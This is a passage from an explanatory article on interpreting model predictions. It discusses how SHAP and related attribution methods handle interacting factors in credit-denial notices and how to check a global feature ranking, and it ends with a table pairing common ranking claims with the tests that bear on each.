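Ranking factors by the effect of correcting them alone isn't always better. Suppose an applicant has both factors, and either one is enough to trigger the penalty of 4. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors score 0 and the notice omits the largest penalty. SHAP would give each factor 2. Listing the two factors together as one reason might avoid both problems, but lenders would first have to find such pairs.

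The law doesn't settle how to divide the interaction. It requires lenders to give the actual principal reasons, but under the official interpretation they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The purpose of the notice is a clearer guide to choosing the reference profile. An applicant wants to know why they fell short of approval, so Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing them with someone who only just qualified. The bank's method allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, with every feature at its favourable 75th percentile.

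They also proved that choosing the factors with the largest SHAP scores is the same as choosing the notice that does best on a particular correlation test. The method would therefore always do best on that test, so doing best on it wouldn't be independent evidence that the notice is right.

### Choosing a measure and a test

Shanklin and colleagues deal only with explanations of single predictions, so applying their argument to global rankings is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because global tests involve the same choices. In the earlier example with "the", "refund" and "heirloom", changing only the comparisons moved one ranking from last place to first. Global tests also need a rule for how much weight to give each example.

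Before choosing between two rankings, one can check whether they really disagree. Sarpong and Commey recommend first confirming that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, for instance whole words rather than parts of words. The next steps are to compare how the methods replace missing features and to measure their sampling error against a longer run. There may be no disagreement left to resolve if one ranking explains a raw class score and the other explains a probability, or if a longer run changes the order.

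The remaining choice depends on the purpose. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen suggest assessing a feature alone to find a cheap measurement or a substitute for one that is unavailable. To decide whether to collect an additional measurement, they recommend assessing what it adds to the others. They reserve Shapley values for sharing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing. This advice is about predicting an outcome, but marginal replacement is more useful for auditing an existing model.

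The table lists common claims about a global ranking with a test that bears on each.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Changing the top feature alone changes predictions most | Replace one feature at a time and measure the average change in predictions |
| Predictions depend on the top features as a group | Remove them together and compare with random groups of the same size |
| The top features are enough to produce the predictions | Keep only those features and compare the outputs with the original ones |
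| The sizes of the scores are right | Compare them with measured effects of the same kind of change |
| The top features make this model accurate | Compute SAGE or permutation importance on labelled data not used in training |
| This model can run without the bottom features | Replace them all with fixed values and compare predictions on real examples |
| A new model would not need the bottom features | Retrain without them and measure accuracy on new data |
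| The ranking holds for everyone | Compute it separately for different groups or regions |
| The order is not due to chance | Repeat it with new samples and, for claims about the data, with retrained models |
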